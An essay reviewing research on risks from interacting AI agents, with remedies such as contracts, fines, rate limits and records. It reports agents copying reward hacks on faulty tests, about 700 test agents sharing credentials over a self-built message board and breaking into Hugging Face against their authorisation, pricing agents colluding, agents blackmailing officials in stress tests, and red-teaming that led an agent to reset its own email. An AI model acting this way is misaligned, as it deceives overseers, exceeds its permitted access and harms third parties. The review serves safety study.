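### Two weeks with live agents

Agents outside such tests also deal with people, who may be trying to trick them. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, studied this in February 2026. The researchers gave lasting memory, email accounts and access to a chat service to six agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them.

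In one of the reported failures, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In a second, agents shared libellous claims with other agents. In both, the receiving agent accepted something it should have checked or refused.

Other failures were attacks by people. One involved a single agent, called Ash. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email client and lost access to its mail.

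The distinction is not entirely clear, because people started most of the agents' actions, and a researcher may well have set off the spread between agents too. An agent can repeat a false claim in good faith even when the person who planted it meant to cause harm. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they would happen unprovoked.

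### Cheating by example

Agents can pick up behaviour as well as false beliefs from one another. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one of the code tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent could also cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

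Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. He then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. A label showed whether the code had passed the tests and been accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that gap could have arisen because certain problems were easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat. Vaid therefore planted the same cheat in many agents' records and varied only the notes about it. When the cheat was labelled as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. With an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that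 then saw them cheated anyway.

Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because it looks like permission, or just because it shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. Of 68 agents that worked alone and had seen no example of cheating, 30 cheated after reading that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated with neither that sentence nor an example, which supports the permission explanation. The agents that copied rejected cheats had no such permission, so they had probably learned a method.

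Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time.

These two figures may exaggerate the neighbours' influence. Cheating spread on only one of the two problems the networks worked on. On the other, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. On the problem where cheating spread, 11% of the agents whose behaviour Vaid had not fixed cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, or about 21 of the 191 such agents in a network. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of those 21 could not have copied it. They may instead have reacted to honest failures, which suggest that correct code will not pass. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents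 cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. But in the networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, which is consistent with agents also copying one another.

Both main results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra agents 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result might not hold elsewhere.

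Honest agents could slow the spread by speaking up early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated when it was already recorded as accepted.

Better foresight would probably not have stopped these agents from cheating. Their instructions stated the rule, and they could see which code passed the tests. An agent that doesn't care about the rule has more reason to cheat if it correctly predicts that the tests will accept the cheat.

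### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents went from cheating on a test to breaking into Hugging Face, and California later sued OpenAI over the incident. OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit specific software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

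The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these agents made mistakes.

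The attack began with a false belief about how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they told newcomers that the scorer was strict, and hundreds of agents looked for ways to get past a check that did not exist. Repeating the claim added no evidence beyond their reading of one paper.

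Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face might have clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. Early the next day it found a way to get private data from the company's servers, and others joined in. By the time Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, the agents had broken into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

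METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 agents mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could give several reasons, and METR did not check the labels in detail.

Agents were also influenced by their peers' example. Anderson quotes one that justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it". Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, but its peers urged it to go ahead, and it concluded that the sacrifice was "rational". An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to make that sacrifice, unless it believed it had already failed.

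### Did the group make the agents worse?

The message board may simply have gathered agents that were already misbehaving. Agents usually found it while looking for a way to cheat, and they were most likely to look for one when their task was impossible. According to OpenAI, the 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Anderson suggests that this may also explain why no agent is known to have tried to report or stop the others.

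METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack. Since these agents were already there, gathering cannot explain the change in their behavior, which came from something that happened on the board.

That still does not prove that the group made the agents more willing to do harm. The board gave them credentials and methods that few could have found alone, and each might have attacked Hugging Face by itself with the same access. To find out, OpenAI would have had to give similar agents that access but no contact with the others.

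Vaid's experiments provide that kind of comparison for a milder offence. Vaid chose which agents would see a teammate cheat, so the cheaters could not have sought each other out, and seeing the cheat still led most of them to do the same. This makes it more likely that the agents at Hugging Face were also influenced by each other's example, although passing a faulty test is much less serious than breaking into a company. The most plausible account is that impossible tasks brought together agents that were already cheating, and the group then gave them the means and a justification for something worse.

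OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely give up, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels to work together, so some of their readiness to join a group predated the test.

A group can also restrain its members. One agent found a way to send email and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It worried that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access) and asked the board for consent or a veto. According to METR, ethical concerns stopped the agents from going ahead.

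The agents' failure to anticipate explains at most part of the break-in. If they had known that nobody would check how they got their answers, they would probably have submitted them and left Hugging Face alone. But they would still have cheated, and if the check had been real, knowing about it would not have removed their motive for the break-in. They also predicted one another well enough to divide up the work, and better predictions might have made the attack more efficient.

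The agents knew that they were not supposed to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. METR describes only one agent that refused to take part at all. Most of the others were indifferent in the sense used for the restaurant assistants, because they understood that the attack was out of bounds but gave this too little weight.

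The people running the tests more clearly failed to foresee what would happen. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company wiped that board on 6 July while fixing a security flaw and restarted its tests the next day. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had built a new board.

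## What helps: better foresight or rules between systems

Wiping the message board stopped OpenAI's agents only briefly, because they still had impossible tasks and a way to reach one another. A more lasting remedy would have to change the agents or the conditions under which they interact. Developers can train each agent to predict others better or to care more about them. They can also add rules, limits and records that apply to every agent in a system.

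### Eighty agents and one game

In its August 2026 research, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 copies of a Claude model spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. An agent proposed a change by opening a pull request, and the change became part of the game only when someone merged it into the main version.

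Anthropic measured what share of pull requests the agents had merged by the end. A low share means wasted work, often because two agents made incompatible changes. But a high share could just mean that no one touched anyone else's files, so Anthropic also measured code sharing. For each agent,

code sharing = Σ *w* × *o*

where *w* is the share of the agent's own code that sits in a given file, *o* is the share of that file written by others, and the sum covers all files. If an agent writes 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. An agent that works only in its own files scores 0.

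Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked in the same files. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and abandoned many that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs by barely working together. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files, so it seldom had to predict what another agent would change. This is a sensible way to avoid conflicts when a job divides into independent parts, but it leaves nobody responsible for making the parts work together.

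Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that shared a good deal of code and still merged most of their changes. This shows that newer models can do both, but Anthropic doesn't explain why these agents succeeded. They may have predicted their teammates better or just handled conflicts more carefully.

Telling the agents how to organise made little difference. Anthropic told some groups of agents which teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play-testers, and gave others a chief executive whose assignments every agent had to accept. All the games were bad, with interfaces that were impossible to understand and a pace that no human could follow.

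### Better prediction without better goals

Developers can also train agents to anticipate others. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method in which an agent learns to influence how another agent learns. Most training treats the opponent's behaviour as given, but here the opponent keeps adapting, so the agent can discover which of its moves will change the opponent's later behaviour. In games where both could gain, the trained agents led their partners to outcomes that were good for both. In competitive games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they steered opponents towards whatever benefited the trained agents most. The training improved foresight in both cases, but whether the other agent benefited depended on the game.

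Another option is to limit how hard an agent pursues its goal. The agent can stop at a good enough result or choose at random from its best few options, as a design called a quantilizer does. Manheim thinks such limits can keep an agent from exploiting others or from pushing a measure too far by accident, but he does not think they prevent systemic failures that come from interaction. In his threshold model, ten agents that each settle for 11 when they could have taken far more still exceed the shared limit of 100, because none can see the total.

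Restraint can also be a disadvantage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home the catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time, and argue for investing as seriously in the conditions between agents as in the agents themselves.

### Changing what pays

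*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both halves of that argument with six language models. The models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, including the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma, and each was told to maximise its own points. The researchers then added rules. The table shows average scores, where 0% is the result if everyone is selfish and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates.

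| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners too | 23% |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for agents who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts that impose payments between players | 80% |

Without added rules, the newer models almost always made the selfish choice, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

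A contract can change what each choice is worth. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. If they sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2 = 1, and cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1 whatever the other player does, so neither needs to predict the other's choice.

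Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever model scores best. Without rules, the average fell from 7% to 2% as users left the more cooperative models. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it rose to 99% or more. Competition between developers could therefore make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the rules they operate under.

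The quality of the agents still mattered under these rules. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational agents could sustain full cooperation under every kind of rule in the table, with a small reservation about the simpler form of reputation. The gaps arose because models used the rules badly. With a mediator available, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87% when it reasoned first, while GPT-4o scored 24%, partly because it sometimes randomised its choice to stay unpredictable.

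### When a rule costs more than it saves

Contracts did much worse in a busier setting. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a market where 18 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Either side of a trade could take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added as many as 16 programs that always cheated.

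Honest agents earned 29% more with a free mediator that guaranteed delivery than with communication alone. Contracts left them about 7% worse off. Each contract required a proposal, a signature and delivery, and the agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts. A complaints court with a filing fee cost honest agents about 30% of their earnings. Letting agents pay to punish cheats reduced honest agents' earnings by 43%, mainly because each agent preferred to leave the punishing to others.

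Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, with one model, so the smaller differences may be chance. In a later test of the mediator, a run with deliberate saboteurs happened to score 14% higher than the run with simple cheats. The losses from courts and punishment are harder to attribute to chance.

Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts leave some situations uncovered, no set of rules can fully close the gap between selfish play and the best result for the group. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it. This favours changing agents' goals, which better foresight does not do.

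### Forums, limits and stops

Agents can use a shared forum to stop miscoordinating, by announcing what they are doing and agreeing on a protocol. The protocol may be as simple as the line in GovSim stating how much agents could safely catch. Anthropic suggests a forum to address the flood of job requests, but warns that whether it works depends on the agents' motives and on how readily the model collaborates.

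The measured benefits are mixed. In one test, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. In code that both searched, the computation used per flaw was similar. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group found flaws that the separate agents missed. Its members specialised and built their own tools. The game-building groups all had a forum too, but the older models still clashed.

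A communication channel between agents can also help them collude. Anthropic's pricing agents used a private channel to fix prices, and OpenAI's agents shared credentials on theirs. Making the channel public would help investigators, but agents could still match each other's prices using a public list.

Rate limits interrupt escalation over a shared resource. If the job system had accepted one request a minute from each agent, no agent could have flooded it, and none would have lost its place by holding back. Anthropic does not report testing this. A limit shared by a whole group may backfire, since the Mythos 5 agents that fought in their workspace were competing partly over a shared rate limit. A separate limit for each agent avoids that problem, unless an agent can get more requests by launching copies of itself.

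Automatic halts interrupt feedback loops. In 2010, a five-second pause did this by stopping the whole E-mini market at once. A halt needs a signal that something is wrong, and a collapsing price is easy to detect. But if a way of cheating on tests spreads through a team of AI systems, the tests still pass, so their results would not trigger a halt.

Human arbitration suits conflicts like the one over three programming languages, where only the users could say whose instructions should take priority. Agents that reached a truce often requested human arbitration. But people are slow, and in 2018 Manheim already considered human oversight infeasible in many systems. It would make sense for the system to stop the agents automatically and for a person to then decide.

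### Fines for colluding firms

The most developed proposal for rules between agents is *Institutional AI*, presented in two papers from January 2026, one theoretical and one experimental. The theory paper argues that agents that each pass an audit can still drift into collusion, so safety should come from enforceable rules around them. The rules are set out in a "governance graph", a public list of the states an agent can be in and what moves it between them. An agent starts as active and can be warned, fined or suspended, with defined ways back.

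The aim is to make collusion unprofitable. If *p* is the chance that the system detects and punishes collusion, *S* is the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, the rules deter a purely selfish firm when

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the system catches one case in four, the penalty must be at least $400.

In *Institutional AI*, two firms run by language models competed in a market for two goods, and each chose how much of each good to produce. Without rules, the firms often divided the market by each specialising in one good. The paper reports 90 games under each of three conditions. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of games without rules and in 44% when the firms' written instructions banned collusion, a difference that could easily be chance. It appeared in 5.6% when a program monitored the market and imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit.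 This improvement held for all six combinations of models.

This is strong evidence that enforcement had an effect the written ban did not, but weaker evidence that customers were better off. The program looked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers scored collusion on the same two features, so firms that learned to stay just under the thresholds would have counted as a success. The paper acknowledges that fixed thresholds invite such gaming. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that drop. The threat of enforcement was not enough on its own, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 games.

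*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) objects that such experiments rely on heavily restricted setups, often with two agents and a fixed way of interacting. A third firm, or a firm that could talk to its rival, might find ways around the rules.

### Who keeps the record

Fines and reputations both require a reliable record of which agent did what. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied such records in a simulated town where ten agents built on Grok models could burn down buildings, steal, punch and intimidate. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and reported every run.

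Signing every action, so that nobody could deny it later, did not change the amount of crime when nothing used the signatures. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But offenders still gained on average from a crime such as intimidation, which earned them 80 points. A proven report took away 210 points, but victims reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points.

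One agent committed 86% of those crimes and typically offended again within an hour of being punished. It was instructed to create conflict through physical confrontations, so it was closer to a malicious agent than to one that failed to foresee harm. An agent pursuing profit might respond better to fines, as the firms in *Institutional AI* seem to have done.

Refusing a harmful action before it took effect worked every time. In five runs there were 191 crimes without rules and none with refusal, as expected when software blocks the action. When the researchers rationed intimidation in one run, however, agents turned to punching once the ration ran out. Refusal also works only if an action is recognisably harmful. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the failure of their shared energy reserve to the cumulative effect of many withdrawals. No single withdrawal would have looked worth refusing,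 so a rule would have to cap the total.

Rules between systems can also fail if whoever runs them is dishonest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the records. There was no crime when the host was honest, but when the researchers programmed it to cheat, its own agents committed 71 crimes, and the host upheld none of the 42 complaints and confirmed all 55 of its own false accusations. The same forms of cheating failed when every organisation checked the records for itself.

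Another weakness of reputation is that an agent with a bad record may be able to return under a new name. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a new name could even be an advantage. Reputation seems to help more when agents can act on it. Ng and Shen found that honest agents did 9% worse with published scores than with communication alone, but 12% better when agents could also drop untrustworthy partners.

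### Testing agents together

Developers must find the failures before they can choose among these remedies. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams built on the same model. The 12 tasks set business goals against ethics. Ten came from cases where American regulators had penalised companies, such as a bank that increased its lending profits through discrimination. Human raters scored the ethics of the business proposals without knowing which came from teams. The single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 out of 1, and the teams' averaged 0.38.

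Dividing the work seems to have caused much of this. An agent that had to handle a whole proposal considered who might get hurt, while an agent that only had to produce a financial projection usually did not. Other agents ignored those that raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. In a software task, one agent planned to recommend as much misinformation as possible, and another agent that had written a more balanced system approved the plan. Testing the single agent would not have revealed any of these problems.

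Using a better model, Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.1, shrank the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams from 0.48 to 0.05 in the business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital task, but the gap stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Changing the structure of the teams made little difference, as in Anthropic's game experiment. The study doesn't show how common the problem is, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out the conflict and found no consistent gap with GPT models.

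Testing one arrangement of agents may not be enough. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents acted shifted approval rates by up to 59 percentage points. That figure is for a small Llama model, but the effects were consistent across model sizes, and the paper argues that the traits that make single models more capable also make groups more sensitive to their arrangement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the agents together, set up as they will run in practice, over many rounds of interaction, because failures from interaction take time to develop and question-and-answer tests generally miss them.

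The system cards that developers publish with new models include some results for groups of agents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a group of agents scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and a single agent scored 83.73%, but this test measures capability rather than safety. The summary of agent safety in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 covers malicious use, automated influence campaigns and resistance to hidden instructions, all of which a tester can examine one agent at a time. The card for *Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes Vending-Bench, whose multi-player version produced the cartels. The most striking safety finding about groups in Anthropic's release reports, the fights among Mythos 5 agents, came from a setup fault.

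### From simulation to deployment

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, doubt that any test before release can be conclusive. They recommend starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to situations where mistakes have larger consequences, while checking the results against real data and deliberate attacks. Their advice is for an organisation that controls all its agents. The two Amazon sellers could not have tested their programs together in advance, since neither had the other's. But bordeebook could have tested its rule against a simulated rival that always undercut it slightly, and prices would have spiralled within a few rounds. To see this, profnath would have needed a simulated rival that always charged about a quarter more.

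A single run of a simulation is a poor guide to the next run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their town with the cheating host five times under identical rules and counted 4, 32, 13, 9 and 13 crimes. A researcher who ran it only once could have reported very little crime or a great deal. Simulations may also be a poor guide to how mixed groups of agents will behave in real use if the simulated agents believe nothing is real or are all copies of one model.

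Pricing provides the closest thing to a real-world test of simulation. German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software responded to price cuts much as Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers did. The simulation correctly predicted how sellers would react, but a regulator could not have used it to estimate how much more drivers would pay.

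## Whether the risk is distinct

Hammond and colleagues argue that multi-agent risks are distinct from the risks of single agents and of less advanced technologies, and that work on those other risks will not necessarily reduce multi-agent ones. They therefore think developers need to do more than make each system safe. Agents that each serve their own principal well can still clash when the principals' interests differ. Small errors can compound across a network, and a group can acquire dangerous abilities or goals that none of its members has.

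"Distinct" could mean four things. The harm may have a cause that a single system could not have, it may be missed by tests of single systems, it may remain after developers have fixed every system, or it may be worse than anything a single system would do. A risk can be distinct in one of these ways but not in the others. If two self-driving cars trained in different countries block an ambulance, the harm is distinct in its cause, which requires two cars, but not in its severity, since one car with faulty brakes could do as much damage.

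### Causes that need more than one agent

Hammond and colleagues exclude from their survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This criterion rules out the basic problem of aligning an agent with its principal, and it would also rule out Anthropic's four break-ins, since each model worked alone.

An essay by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) shows why such a rule is useful. SIPRI's researchers argue that agents can behave badly together even if no individual agent has an alignment problem. But one of their examples of unexpected behaviour is a set of stress tests in which Claude tried to blackmail company officials. A single agent can do that, so the example does not support their point.

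One way to apply the rule is to imagine a single controller that makes every agent's decisions and gives equal weight to every principal. In the route game, the controller would send one car each way, and the cars' average score would rise from 3 to 4. The loss therefore comes from having two separate decision-makers. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, the controller would see at once that the instructions conflicted. Two users would still be disappointed, but there would be no sabotage.

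With price collusion, by contrast, replacing the separate programs with a single controller would leave customers worse off. A controller that set prices for two competing shops would be a monopolist and would earn 1 on Calvano and colleagues' profit scale, where the separate programs averaged 0.85. So overcharging does not require several agents. But customers rely on competition between agents for protection, and the programs can undermine that competition without either of them malfunctioning.

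Compounding errors are a weaker case for a distinct risk. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, whether one agent takes all the steps or fifty agents take ten each. This should not count as a distinct risk under Hammond and colleagues' own rule. Using several agents adds a new risk only when one agent's mistake makes another's more likely, as when an agent treats a copied figure as independent confirmation.

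The spread of cheating is harder to classify. Vaid's agents faced the same temptation to cheat whether they worked alone or in teams, but they were much more likely to give in after a teammate's cheat was accepted. Hammond and colleagues would include this, because their taxonomy covers risks that are "much more challenging" with several agents as well as those that emerge only with several agents. That is reasonable for planning research, but it means that some of the risks they call distinct are single-agent problems that get worse when agents interact.

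### What tests of single systems miss

In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon interact. One reason, according to SIPRI's researchers, is that most safety evaluations take place inside individual laboratories, and no framework requires or enables laboratories to test their agents against one another's. The researchers suggest neutral test environments, with bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinating the work.

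A developer can learn more on its own than this suggests if it simulates the other agents. To measure how readily an agent would copy a cheat, Vaid planted one in the record the agent read instead of using a live teammate. The lying scout in Anthropic's test of trust was a script. Calvano and colleagues exposed retaliation among their programs by forcing one to cut its price.

Simulation works less well when developers do not know what to simulate. The developer of the American car could have discovered the ambulance problem with a scripted partner only after thinking of a country where drivers move left to make way. Developers also cannot find out how many other agents will use the same resource, or what rules other companies have given those agents.

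Testing real agents together quickly becomes expensive as the number of models grows. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If one developer releases a new version, 9 of the pairs and 36 of the groups of three need testing again. These counts leave out the number of copies of each model, the tools they have and the order in which they act, and even the order can change the result substantially. Testing could in principle reveal much of the harm between agents, but testers will have to choose a small sample of combinations and will miss some failures.

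### What remains after every system is fixed

Whether harm would remain after every system was fixed depends on what the fix includes. If each agent did exactly what its principal wanted and predicted the others perfectly, ignorance would no longer cause harm. But as the delegation games show, incentives alone could still eliminate nearly all of the possible benefit.

The result changes if the agents also care about one another. Suppose each agent adds a fraction *w* of the other's score to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma where both agents grab and get 1 instead of 99, if one agent holds back, holding back is now worth 99 + 99*w* to the other and grabbing is worth 100. Holding back is better once *w* is above 1/99, or about 1%. The threshold is the same if the partner grabs, so even very slight concern for the other agent would prevent the loss.

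The route game requires each car to put more weight on the other's payoff. When the other car is on the autobahn, the beachfront road is worth 2 + 6*w* and the autobahn 3 + 3*w*, so a car gives way only if *w* is above ⅓. A new problem then arises because each car prefers whichever road the other avoids, and if both take the beachfront, both score 0. Accurate prediction, which would not have helped the selfish cars, could help here, as could a simple rule about who gives way. Changing the agents' goals can thus turn a conflict into miscoordination, which better prediction can prevent.

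Much of this harm is an alignment problem only if alignment means giving some weight to everyone an agent affects, rather than just serving its principal. That wider meaning is attractive, but even under it, a single developer often cannot solve the problem by improving its own agent. A developer that builds a more considerate restaurant assistant, for example, may lose users to its rivals.

Some people expect the problem to fade because more capable agents will learn to anticipate one another. The peaceful endings that newer Claude models reached in the language experiment fit this view. But Hammond and colleagues expect this to hold mainly for agents with the same goal. They argue that people whose interests conflict may deploy stronger agents to gain an advantage, which could make conflicts faster and larger. They also point out that AI systems could help settle disputes by looking for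 compromises, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators.

Some systems may also be better at anticipation than others. Companies do not all replace their software when a better model appears, so a new agent may share a market with a ten-year-old pricing rule. The new agent could use its foresight to avoid a price spiral, or it could work out the old rule and exploit it.

### Noticing trouble and asking

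Another objection is that a well-aligned agent would notice when something was going wrong and ask a person. On this view, the earlier experiments showed failures of single-system alignment that happened to occur in groups.

The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection. The agents knew that the company's systems were off limits, and most joined the attack anyway. If each agent had refused or reported the problem, the attack would not have happened. The group supplied credentials and encouragement, but the agents still had a safe choice. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in every case that Vaid recorded, which shows that an agent can resist a teammate's bad example.

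Asking is less useful when the person who answers is responsible for only one of the agents. If a restaurant assistant asked its user whether to book every table in town, the user might say yes. The owner of a petrol station has no reason to stop software that raises the station's margin. If each of the three language agents had asked its own user which language the program should be in, the answers could have been Rust, Go and TypeScript. Someone with authority over all three agents would have had to decide, and competing companies usually have no such person.

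Too many agents may also ask at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. The two advertising agents in Agrawal and colleagues' model stopped waiting for their manager's approval once both were active. An agent's willingness to ask is valuable, but its developer cannot assume that it will still ask when it is in a group, or that anyone will be free to answer.

### Harm that people and markets already cause

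Fishing fleets depleted fish stocks and companies fixed prices long before they used AI. Hammond and colleagues accept that the conditions behind such multi-agent failures are not specific to AI, but argue that AI systems differ from people and companies in ways that change both the particular dangers and the possible remedies.

One difference is that software is easy to copy. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances. If a company hired 1,000 human traders, they would have different experience and disagree with one another, but 1,000 copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time.

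Another difference is that programs can keep prices high without leaving the evidence of an agreement on which competition law usually relies.

This objection therefore counts against the claim that the harm is new, but not against the claim that it differs from the harm a single system causes. It also suggests that regulators may be able to adapt many existing rules, such as traffic rules, trading halts and catch limits. The E-mini's five-second pause, for example, worked on programs as well as it would have worked on people.

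### The evidence before and after February 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The report has no separate section on harm from interactions between AI agents.

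Some of that harm would fit under these headings. A flood of job requests, for example, is arguably a reliability problem. But two pricing programs can keep prices high without malfunctioning or anyone using them maliciously, and the harm does not mainly affect jobs or autonomy. A list organised around what one system does, or what one person does with it, can easily have no obvious place for such a case.

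Bengio and colleagues also warned that AI was improving quickly while evidence about its risks was "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". This was especially true of groups of agents. A year earlier, Hammond and colleagues had written that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare and that operators often kept existing ones under tight control, as in automated warehouses.

Several incidents later in 2026 showed that harmful behaviour among capable agents also occurs when researchers have not arranged it. In June, Anthropic reported that agents doing its internal work had started shutting one another down after a setup fault. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into a real company.

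These incidents, however, are poor evidence of what happens when agents with different owners interact in ordinary use. In each case one company owned all the agents, and OpenAI's were taking a test. The best evidence still comes from share trading in 2010 and German petrol stations after 2017, where the programs were far simpler than today's agents.

Most of the experiments put copies of one model in an artificial setting, which could exaggerate the danger or hide it. Copies are more likely than a mixed group to make the same mistake, but they may also find it easier to agree on a truce. The simulated vending machines and Tewolde and colleagues' games mixed models from different developers and still produced cartels and selfish choices.

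Using copies of one model is also more realistic than it sounds. Nearly all the agents on OpenAI's improvised message board were copies of one model, and a company that wants a hundred agents will often run a hundred copies. The artificial setting is a bigger concern, because agents may behave differently when they think the situation isn't real.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see the whole panel's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

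For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 109 said they knew about multi-agent risks. The survey's definition covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures and new security vulnerabilities, so it included deliberate attacks as well as unforeseen harm.

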